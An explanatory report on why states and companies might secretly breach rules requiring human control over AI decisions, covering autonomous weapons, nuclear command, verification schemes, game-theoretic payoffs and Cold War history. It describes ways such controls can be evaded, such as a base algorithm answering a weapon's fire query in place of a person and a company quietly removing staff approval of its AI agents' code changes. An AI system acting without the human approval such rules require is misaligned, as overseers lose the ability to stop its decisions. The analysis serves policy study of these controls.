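# Incentives to break human-control rules when compliance cannot be seen

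## What human-control rules require and why a breach can stay hidden

A human-control rule is a promise or law that requires a person to make, or be able to stop, a decision that a machine could make alone. Governments discuss such rules mainly for attacks in war and the use of nuclear weapons. AI companies also face the question of whether to require human control internally, where software can do work that staff used to approve.

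The most debated version of a human-control rule concerns individual attacks. Around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024). A remote operator watches the video, judges the scene and decides what to attack. A human-control rule for these aircraft requires a person to approve every attack. A state breaches it by letting the onboard computer pick the target and fire. The aircraft then counts as an autonomous weapon, which the United Nations defines, according to the legal news service Jurist, as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

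A human-control rule for nuclear weapons reserves the decision to use them for a human leader. How much the rule forbids depends on its wording. If it covers only the decision, a state may still let software sort the radar warnings the leader relies on. If it also covers the information behind the decision, the state has to keep far more under human control and could breach the rule in many more places.

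A company can bind itself in a similar way. Suppose it promises that an employee will approve every change that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) make to the code of its next model. The agents could make these changes faster without the employee. The company breaches the promise if it switches off the approval step but leaves its public policy unchanged.

A party breaches a human-control rule when it lets a machine make a decision that it still promises to leave to a person. The breach is hidden when rivals cannot observe it before the system goes into action. A party can also keep a person at the console who approves everything without judging it, which looks just like compliance from outside.

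### Why software leaves so little to see

Arms inspectors have mostly looked for physical objects. If states banned all armed uncrewed vehicles, inspectors could check for bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points under the wings. Altmann would prefer that ban because it would be easier to verify, but concedes that it comes too late, since too many countries own such aircraft and will not give them up soon.

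A rule that permits remotely controlled weapons but forbids autonomous ones gives an inspector no physical feature to look for, because both can use the same airframe, camera and radio link. The only difference is whether the control software waits for a human command before firing. An inspector could in principle read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse this as much too intrusive. Even finding no autonomous attack function would prove little, because the owner could upload a version with one soon after the inspector left. Altmann therefore considers confirming compliance in advance "virtually impossible". The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, likewise called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

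Nuclear command is even harder to inspect. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the retired US general Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. AI in one of those networks could shape what a president believes about an incoming attack without the president knowing that AI was involved. A government might therefore not know whether it was itself complying with a broadly worded rule. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures, but judged that the mere perception that a state was doing so could be destabilising. This suggests a problem for honest states too, since they have no easy way to show that they comply.

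A rival might notice a breach before, during or after a weapon's use, but before use it has almost nothing to go on. During use, a weapon may react faster than any operator could, or a swarm may split into more independent groups than any realistic number of people could steer. Altmann treats such signs as reasons to investigate. They appear only where autonomy changes the weapon's visible behaviour, so a drone that picks its own targets at a human pace would show neither.

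For the time after use, Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed a scheme in 2013. It works as follows:

- The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired. Both recordings stay with the state that made the attack.
- Software computes a hash from each recording. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anybody alters a single bit of the recording, and from which nobody can reconstruct the contents.
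- Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its code to the weapon over the radio link. The weapon's copy of the code is evidence that a working link existed. The station's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's.
- Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes at intervals. Months later, when the footage has lost its military value, they request the recordings of some attacks, which they choose at random or on suspicion, and check that these still produce the same codes.

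This would cost little, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, and it would expose a state that doctored its footage. It was still a concept in 2024, and Altmann wanted systematic study of how a state might cheat. The codes protect a recording only once it exists. If a state let a weapon fire without recording it, the state would have nothing to hand over, and inspectors would need other evidence, such as wreckage, to learn of the attack at all. Altmann puts the delay at months and probably not much more than a year. A state could accept that for drone strikes, but after a nuclear launch the finding would come too late to be of use.

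A company's rivals have less evidence of whether it follows the rules than a state's rivals do. They see the finished product but cannot watch the approval step, and there is no battlefield on which an unusually fast decision would stand out.

### What states have promised so far

The most prominent promise on nuclear weapons dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). China's official summary echoed the point, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

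Shanahan describes the commitment as non-binding, and its text includes no means of checking compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in nuclear command systems. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, stresses this distinction. The US State Department's first draft of a political declaration on military AI used broader language, asking governments to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

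Since then the United States has restated its own side of the promise in wider terms. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration pledged to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing such decisions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes both texts. These are statements of American policy, which the United States can change unilaterally.

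Progress between the powers has been vaguer. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published in May, suggested that Donald Trump and Xi reaffirm the 2024 commitment and perhaps go further. The two met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), the three leaders repeated that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no time frame for it. They announced no arms-control commitments, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

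A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every drone strike, but the second would let a state automate most strikes and still claim that each major operation began with a human order. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

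States negotiate rules on autonomous weapons more generally under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. At its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts a mandate to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that they put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. A binding text is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028 and may never come.

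Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. The weapons are spreading, and alarm is growing over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Defense Department to update its rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Altmann found it striking in 2024 that verification, prominent in earlier arms-control debates, hardly figured in the debate over autonomous weapons.

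### A payoff table for two rivals

Whether a party keeps such a promise depends on what it gains by breaking it and what it expects the other side to do. The table shows these incentives for two parties, A and B. Each chooses whether to comply or breach, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. A higher number is a better outcome for the party that receives it.

| | B complies | B breaches |
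|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 1 + g |
| **A breaches** | A gets 1 + g, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The temptation, g, is how much more a party gains per period by breaching while the other complies than it would if both complied. Faster weapons raise g. The risk that a party's own machine attacks the wrong target reduces g and can lower it below zero.

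Suppose g = 0.5. If B complies, A gets 1.5 by breaching and 1 by complying. If B breaches, A gets 0 by breaching and −1 by complying. Whatever B does, A does better by breaching, and the same holds for B. So both breach and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would each get if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual breach is its only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

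If g = −0.2, a lone breacher gets 0.8, less than the 1 it would get by complying, so a party that expects the other to comply wants to comply too. A party that expects the other to breach still wants to breach, because it gets 0 by breaching and −1 by complying. This is an assurance game. If neither party randomizes, it has two equilibria, one where both comply and one where both breach.

Even here, A needs a fair amount of trust in B to comply. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's compliance. Complying gives A an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), and breaching gives p(1 + g). Complying is at least as good when p(1 − g) ≥ 1, so for g = −0.2, p must be at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. At 80 per cent, A expects 0.6 from complying and 0.64 from breaching, so it breaches a rule that it would rather see both sides keep. Altmann likewise describes how a party that fears secret cheating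 has a motive to cheat secretly too, however honest it was at the start. When g is above zero, A expects more from breaching however much it trusts B.

The analysis so far covers a single period, but states and companies usually deal with each other for years. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff a year later counts as 0.81. If mutual compliance pays 1 every year, starting now, it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, compared with only 2 if δ = 0.5. A government that expects to lose office soon, or a company that expects one race to settle the market, has a low δ. Future losses can deter a breach only if the rival eventually learns of it and responds, which is doubtful with software.

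Four views of human-control rules differ over these quantities and over how much the table leaves out. Pessimists hold that competition keeps g above zero and software hides the breach, so parties will break any rule that nobody can check. Others reply that leaders want to stay in command for their own reasons, which makes g negative for the most serious decisions, so there is little to enforce. Theorists of repeated games accept that a party may gain from a breach in any one year, but argue that patchy and late evidence can still sustain compliance if the parties care enough about their future dealings. A last group looks to reputation, taboo and costly signals, which are acts that a party intending to breach would find too burdensome to imitate.

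## The view that a rule nobody can check will be broken

Pessimists expect hidden breaches to lead to more breaches, since a state that foresees its rival breaking the rule will break it too rather than be the last to comply. Current and former American officials have made this case most fully, mainly about autonomous weapons.

### The case against unverifiable limits

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. It said such a ban could not be verified, doubted that states could agree on what to prohibit, and expected any commitments from Russia or China to be empty. The commission closed later that year, so its report reflects expert opinion at the time, not current policy.

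The most detailed version of the argument is in Ford (2020), *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, written when Christopher Ford was the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation. Ford considered a proposal that states give the source code of their weapons to an international authority, which would certify whether each weapon could kill autonomously. Like Altmann, he expected governments to refuse and pointed out that they could change the code after approval. He also doubted that the authority could vet the code properly, protect it from theft or notice if a state withheld some of it. A state could even evade the rule without changing the weapon's own software. The weapon would send a query to its base asking whether to shoot, as the rule requires, but an algorithm there would answer rather than a person.

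States could instead sign a ban without inspections, but Ford thought this would bind only scrupulous governments. The United States observes the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a verification protocol. Russia and Syria have kept and used chemical weapons in violation of a treaty that does have inspections. Ford also did not expect pressure from campaigners to substitute for inspections, since the governments most likely to cheat are the least responsive to public pressure. Even a successful ban might therefore disarm democracies while their rivals stayed armed.

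Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear arms control for different reasons. Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to overturn it, so the three lack the shared interest in stability that a treaty depends on. He cites decades of Soviet and Russian cheating, and repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree to limit their arsenals against each other, but have no reason to. Trachtenberg still favours talking to Russia and China, as long as nobody expects an agreement.

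Trachtenberg's objection would apply even if inspectors could read every line of code. In the payoff table's terms, he holds that g, the gain from breaching alone, is positive for Russia and China because they want the advantage for its own sake. Ford's objection depends much more on what outsiders can see.

### What Washington and Moscow argued in 2026

The United States and Russia resisted binding rules in Geneva, and in their public statements that year they mostly gave reasons other than that nobody could check compliance.

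American delegates make the same three arguments at every session on autonomous weapons, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a summary by two outside researchers for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point. The delegates say that humanitarian law already demands human judgement where it matters most, that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does, and that a fixed standard of control would weaken American forces against adversaries who face no such constraint. In March 2026 the delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The amount of judgement required would vary, so a system that shoots down incoming drones may need less live supervision than an armed drone circling over a city.

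The argument about adversaries comes closest to Ford's, but it does not depend on secrecy, because a rival that never signs the rule or automates openly is as unconstrained as one that breaks it secretly. In September the American delegation asked for a mandate of several years and more work on how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal obligations, which it called a transparency measure. These requests appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting. By November the United States was proposing five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

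In a June working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) considered talk of prohibitions premature because states have not yet agreed on what "AI" means. It held that existing law is sufficient and that AI weapons can protect civilians by being more accurate, and it named speed as their main advantage. It accepted human control in principle but left the form to each state. Instead of controlling a weapon directly, a state could limit the types of target, the area or the duration of an operation, test the system well, or train its operators.

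Such a rule would be very hard to breach, because each state would decide for itself what counts as compliance. Russia also opposed what it called arbitrary international oversight, wanted any exchange of information to be voluntary, and objected even to discussing whether AI weapons should be explainable and traceable. Ford and Altmann treat secrecy about weapons software as a constraint that treaty designers must accept. Russia also defends that secrecy in negotiations, so verification is difficult partly because some governments prefer not to be verified.

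The dispute at the November conference never reached the question of inspections. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the standpoint of a treaty supporter. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

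Governments do not always give their real reasons, and either of these two may privately share Ford's doubts. Still, their refusal is poor evidence that they would accept binding limits if there were a way to check them.

Both prefer national legal reviews of new weapons, as Ford did, but outsiders cannot check these either. Russia points out in its paper that the relevant article of the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions does not explain how to conduct a review or require a state to share the result. A defender of reviews can reply that an honest state loses little if its rival skips them, but under a ban it gives up a weapon that its rival might secretly keep.

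### Why a promise may tell a rival nothing

Suppose two states do want a human-control rule, with g = −0.2, so that each prefers mutual compliance to breaching alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) why a mutual promise to comply may achieve nothing even then.

A promise of this kind is cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Consider what B wants A to do:

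- If B plans to comply, it gets 1 when A complies and −1 when A breaches.
- If B plans to breach, it gets 0.8 when A complies and 0 when A breaches.

B wants A to comply whether or not B intends to comply itself, so B will promise to comply either way. Because A would hear the same promise from an honest B and a dishonest one, the promise should not change how suspicious A is. The Lima statement of 2024 is open to this objection, since a government that intended to automate its nuclear decisions would still have had good reason to join it.

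The argument holds whenever g is above −1. If g is below −1, a party that breached alone would get less than 0 and would prefer its rival to breach too, so it would have no reason to lie. This is hard to imagine with weapons, since a state that secretly automates its own seldom wants its enemy to do the same.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in *Cheap Talk* (1996) by distinguishing two properties of promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. B's promise is not self-signalling, as Aumann says, but it is self-committing, because if A believes B and complies, B gets 1 by complying and 0.8 by breaching. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the two players coordinate.

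Laboratory experiments give each side some support. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) found that agreements were fragile in games with the structure Aumann described. Gary Charness (2000) found that messages helped players reach the better outcome when they sent the message before choosing their move, and helped less when they had already chosen. This timing matters for weapons because a government can promise human control before it designs a system, like the players who had not yet chosen, or after its engineers have written the autonomous mode, like those who had.

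A statement that takes nothing to make can also be informative for reasons other than the speaker's good faith. In the autumn of 1876, Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It spent nothing, moved no troops and staked no reputation in public, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) explains why Russia was right to believe the message. A threat can damage the whole relationship, because the threatened state may arm, look for allies or strike first. A government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. Trager compares this to a job interview, where applicants may exaggerate their experience to get better pay, but few people who cannot fly a plane would lie to get a job as a pilot.

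Trager's model concerns threats, which work differently from promises of restraint. A state that believes a threat prepares for it, which hurts a bluffer, whereas a state that believes a promise of human control relaxes, which is what a cheat wants. His result would apply better to a conditional warning, such as a statement that a state will automate its air defences if its rival does. A second result in the same article supports the pessimists, since it shows that highly resolved states sometimes pose as less resolved ones to catch the other side unprepared.

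Pessimists can fairly say that a promise nobody can check is weak evidence of compliance. Whether that makes a rule unworkable depends on how much doubt the parties can tolerate.

### How much doubt a rule can survive

With g = −0.2, as the payoff table implied, A likes the rule but will keep it only if q, its estimate of the chance that B will breach, is one in six or less. Few intelligence services would say they were at least five-sixths sure that a rival's software would comply.

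The limit depends heavily on how much A loses if it alone complies. The table sets this loss at 1, but here it is L, and h = −g is the amount by which A prefers mutual compliance to breaching alone. By complying, A gains h if B complies and loses L if B breaches, so it complies when (1 − q)h ≥ qL, which means q ≤ h/(h + L). With h = 0.2 and L = 1, the limit is again one sixth. If L is only 0.2, because A has other defences and could catch up quickly, A complies as long as the chance that B cheats is no more than one in two. If L is 4, because one surprise attack could decide a war, the limit drops to one in 21. Ford's fear that democracies would disarm alone is a claim that L is large.

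Some planners ignore probabilities and pick the choice whose worst possible result is least bad. Under the original table, A's worst result is −1 if it complies and 0 if it breaches, so this planner always breaches. Because the calculation does not use q, evidence about B's intentions cannot change the decision, and a one in a million chance of betrayal counts as much as certainty. The planner would comply only if breaching alone were worse than being betrayed, which requires g to be below −2.

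Military staffs have a reasonable motive for assuming that a rule nobody can check will be broken, since they get no credit for being optimistic about an enemy. But a state that always assumed this would have to reject every agreement under which a partner's cheating would hurt it more than open competition, including many agreements that states have kept.

### How fear spreads between parties that would rather comply

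Robert Jervis described the wider problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If the difference is visible, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by choosing the defensive posture. It cannot do this when the difference lies in software, because a state that keeps an autonomous mode in reserve, to use only if its radio links fail, looks the same as a state that plans to use it on the first day of a war.

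Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström formally model this fear in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Two states each decide whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows exactly how much the other wants them. Both almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but each has a small chance of being a hostile type that arms whatever the other does. Under certain conditions on the distribution of types, both states are certain to arm, however small that chance is.

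An example with the payoffs used here shows how this can happen. A does not know B's value of g, and B does not know A's. Each could be one of four types:

| Chance of this type | g | Highest chance of a breach that it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | None: it always breaches |
| 15% | −0.05 | 4.8% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 16.7% |
| 60% | −0.5 | 33.3% |

Everybody knows that the hostile type creates at least a 5 per cent chance of a breach. That is slightly more than parties with g = −0.05 can tolerate, so they breach as well, and the chance rises to 20 per cent. Parties with g = −0.2 cannot tolerate that, so they breach too. The chance is then 40 per cent, and even parties with g = −0.5 decide to breach. In the end everybody breaches, although 95 per cent of the possible types would have preferred a rule that both sides kept. If the hostile type had been 4 per cent likely instead of 5, the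 process need not have started. Baliga and Sjöström use a continuous range of types, with enough of them close to breaching at every stage, so in their model even a tiny chance of hostility can be enough to make everybody breach.

They also found that if the hostile type is rare enough, there is an equilibrium with cheap talk in which an arms race becomes very unlikely. It works because moderately suspicious parties reveal themselves by speaking toughly. In the example, if parties with g = −0.05 openly declined to promise anything, hostile parties would make up 5 of the remaining 85 per cent, or about 6 per cent of those who do promise, which everyone else could tolerate. The most hostile parties still make the same promise as the peaceful ones, so the promise does not expose them, but it helps by keeping the suspicion of them from spreading.

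This qualifies Aumann's conclusion. A government that refuses to sign or insists on exceptions may usefully show where it stands. Russia's rivals learn more from its open statement that it sees large advantages in autonomous weapons than they would have from a polite signature.

### What the historical record supports

The pessimists' argument holds only if a party gains by breaching while the other complies (g is above zero), or if its fear of betrayal exceeds what it can tolerate. The lack of inspections makes both conditions more dangerous but does not create either by itself. If g is well below zero and the loss from being betrayed is small, a party can keep an unverifiable rule even when it has considerable doubt about whether the other is complying.

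The National Security Commission itself made such an exception. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons but recommended that the United States affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to say the same. It conceded that nobody could verify such commitments but thought they might still be stabilising. That is hard to reconcile with a general view that unverifiable promises are worthless, but it fits the view that the temptation to break them is weaker for nuclear decisions than for drones.

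Ford's and Trachtenberg's examples of cheating are real, but several concern rules that outsiders could check. Syria used chemical weapons while belonging to a treaty with an inspectorate. Russia broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States found out and withdrew. A determined cheat will evidently break a verifiable rule too. Detection lets the other side stop complying, which limits how long it bears the loss. If the breach stays hidden, the loss could go on for years. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that the United States was observing.

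Nobody knows how often states keep promises that cannot be checked. Breaches become known only when somebody exposes them, and compliance goes unreported, so a count of known cases leaves out both the states that cheated without being caught and the states that kept their promises.

Fear of a rival can also be badly wrong, as it was in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and estimated how many it could build. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 claiming that the United States was falling behind. In June 1961 the main US intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force thought there were more. By September, photographs from the new Corona satellites had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. Soviet leaders had decided not to deploy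 many of their clumsy first missiles and were waiting for a better model.

By then Kennedy had asked Congress to speed up production of American missiles. The gap actually favoured the United States, and many historians count this among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. American planners had used what the Soviet Union could build to estimate what it had built. Someone who reasons that way about AI will set q close to 1 for any rival with competent programmers, because any such rival could write an autonomous mode.

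Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap because missile launchers are large and stand in the open. A photograph can't show whether a drone waits for its operator's approval to fire, so a mistaken belief that a rival has automated its weapons could last much longer than the four years that belief in the missile gap lasted. The fear that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion also proved wrong, although in that case inspectors were on the ground.

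## The view that self-interest keeps humans in command

A state that doubts its rival's promise may still expect the rival to keep people in command, because no government wants its own weapons to fire by mistake. If that fear is strong enough, the temptation, g, is negative even without a treaty, and a treaty mostly records what each side would do anyway. The argument comes from the study of nuclear command, where governments have been able to automate a launch for decades.

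### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver described what he calls the always/never dilemma in testimony to the US Senate, published as Feaver (2017), *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, even after a devastating surprise attack, or an enemy might gain by striking first. It must never work without that order, because a single accidental or unauthorised explosion could start a war.

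Several safeguards serve the "never" half. Coded locks called permissive action links keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Sensors block the explosion unless the warhead has gone through the spin and altitude changes of a real flight, so dropping it does not set it off. Crews check that an order is authentic, and two-person rules prevent anyone from launching alone.

The "always" half relies on communications that can survive an attack and crews who train to act under any conditions. A government can go further by giving officers advance authority to launch (pre-delegation) or by building a system that launches automatically if the leaders are dead.

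Most measures that make it easier to launch when necessary also make it harder to prevent unauthorised launches, and vice versa. A commander who may have to fire after losing contact with the capital must already hold the codes, so a lock cannot stop him from firing without permission. Feaver and Geers (2017) point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that such a commander must also be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everybody below him.

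A fully automatic system would meet the "always" requirement very well, since an enemy could not disable it by killing the president. But nobody would be there to notice a false alarm. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which reported an attack. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, so Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, expects that an AI combining those data would almost certainly have classified the alarm as a real attack. Spotting the mistake required someone who could consider evidence other than the sensor data.

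Feaver told the Senate that every generation of strategic leaders had considered removing people from the launch sequence "foolhardy in the extreme". This is good evidence about American leaders but weaker evidence about others. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, found that scholars had done little to explain why states organise nuclear command as they do and still relied mainly on theories that Feaver and Scott Sagan developed just after the Cold War.

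### What an accident costs its owner

The payoff table can show how fear of an accident might replace a treaty. Suppose that g is 0.5 before counting accidents, and that automation adds a 1 per cent chance per period of an accident that lowers the owner's payoff by 60. The expected loss is 0.6, which reduces g to −0.1. A party that breaches alone now gets 0.9, less than the 1 it would get if both complied, so it is no longer tempted to breach, even without inspections or threats of a penalty from a rival.

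A party's best choice still depends on what its rival does. If both automate, both risk an accident, and each gets −0.6 instead of 0. That is better than the −1 a party gets by complying alone, so a party that is certain its rival will breach will breach too. With these numbers, a party complies if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to comply. If automation added a 2 per cent chance of the same accident, the expected loss would be 1.2, and each party would comply even if the other breached in secret.

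The 1 per cent must be the machine's extra risk, beyond the risk that people would make a similar mistake. This extra risk shrinks as machines become more reliable. If engineers halve it to 0.5 per cent, the expected cost falls to 0.3 and g rises back to 0.2. At about 0.83 per cent, g is zero.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year, whether or not a person is in the loop. At that rate, the harm from an accident would have to be 5 million times the annual value of mutual compliance to cancel a g of 0.5. A government that believed its machines met such a standard would have much less reason to keep people in command, but it might never be able to know that they did. Saltini and Pan borrow their method from the regulation of nuclear power stations, which run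 for years and build up a record of faults, and they concede that states may find the risks of AI in nuclear command impossible to quantify confidently.

The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone except the owner. Suppose the accident still does 60 of damage, but 50 of it falls on foreigners. The owner's expected cost is then only 0.1, and g is 0.4. The foreigners' losses affect the owner's decision only if they can retaliate, impose sanctions or leave an alliance. A nuclear launch against another nuclear power is unusual because the victim probably can retaliate, so much of the damage would fall on the state whose machine made the mistake.

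### Limits that states set for themselves

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, have applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in general. Commanders want weapons that behave as they expect. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre compared a human operator, who can notice a mistake and stop, with a faulty autonomous weapon, which might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If an army owned a thousand copies of the weapon, all of them could have the same fault. An army has good reason to worry about this even if it doesn't care about the law.

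Like Ford, Lin doubts that inspectors could verify limits on military software. He therefore advises states not to rely on mutual agreements to limit AI in their nuclear forces, and to limit their own use of it instead. He considers a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
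- There is a clear right answer to check the output against.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can contain the worst failures.

Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, but deciding whether to launch meets hardly any. A mistake could be catastrophic, no company does anything comparable, leaders may have only minutes to decide, and nobody can check a machine's assessment of an enemy's intentions against the facts.

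The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that some analysts want to delegate nuclear decisions to automated systems, and cites a 2024 article called *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*. Lin's statement that no serious proposal had emerged to entrust the launch decision to a computer may therefore be too reassuring.

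Self-imposed limits also do little to calm a rival, who cannot see them. Participants at the federation's workshop worried that states might assume an adversary had connected its early-warning system directly to its missiles.

### Fear of a disarming strike

The accident calculation leaves out the danger of being unable to fire, and a government that fears this enough may accept a greater risk of firing wrongly. Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states are more likely to use risky forms of automation if they doubt that their forces could survive a first strike. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that every nuclear power would keep launch decisions away from AI, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

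The United States made a milder version of this trade during the Cold War. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had some launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to change it in 1968. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements in 1976. The public does not know whether any remain.

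Feaver and Geers see advantages in pre-delegation. It costs almost nothing compared with communications that could withstand every attack, and the president can set the conditions in advance and take back control if contact returns. Pre-delegation also depends heavily on the officer. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Arceneaux argues in a separate essay that states that delegate early in a crisis endanger stability.

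Pre-delegation does not breach a human-control rule, since a person still decides. But it shows that a government that fears unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons may still accept more risk of it to ensure that the weapons can be used when needed.

The Soviet Union went further towards automation. Its leaders understood how terrible nuclear war would be. Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a launch button in a 1972 exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. But they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and respond. The weapons designer Surikov said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that these doubts were the main reason Soviet leaders leaned towards striking first. Fear for command systems still shapes Russian doctrine, which allows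 Moscow to consider a first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of its warning or communications network, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer to this fear. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates its entry into service to 1985. It worked as follows:

- Leaders who feared an attack gave permission in advance, and duty officers went to a deep bunker.
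- Sensors looked for the tremors, light and pressure of nuclear explosions.
- If the leadership was dead, three duty officers could order the launch of special command missiles.
- These missiles broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which could take off even if their own crews were dead.

Perimeter thus automated much of the chain but left the last decision to people, who would have had no superior to consult. The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* quotes the Russian general Viktor Yesin as saying that the system still works and "has even been improved", without explaining how.

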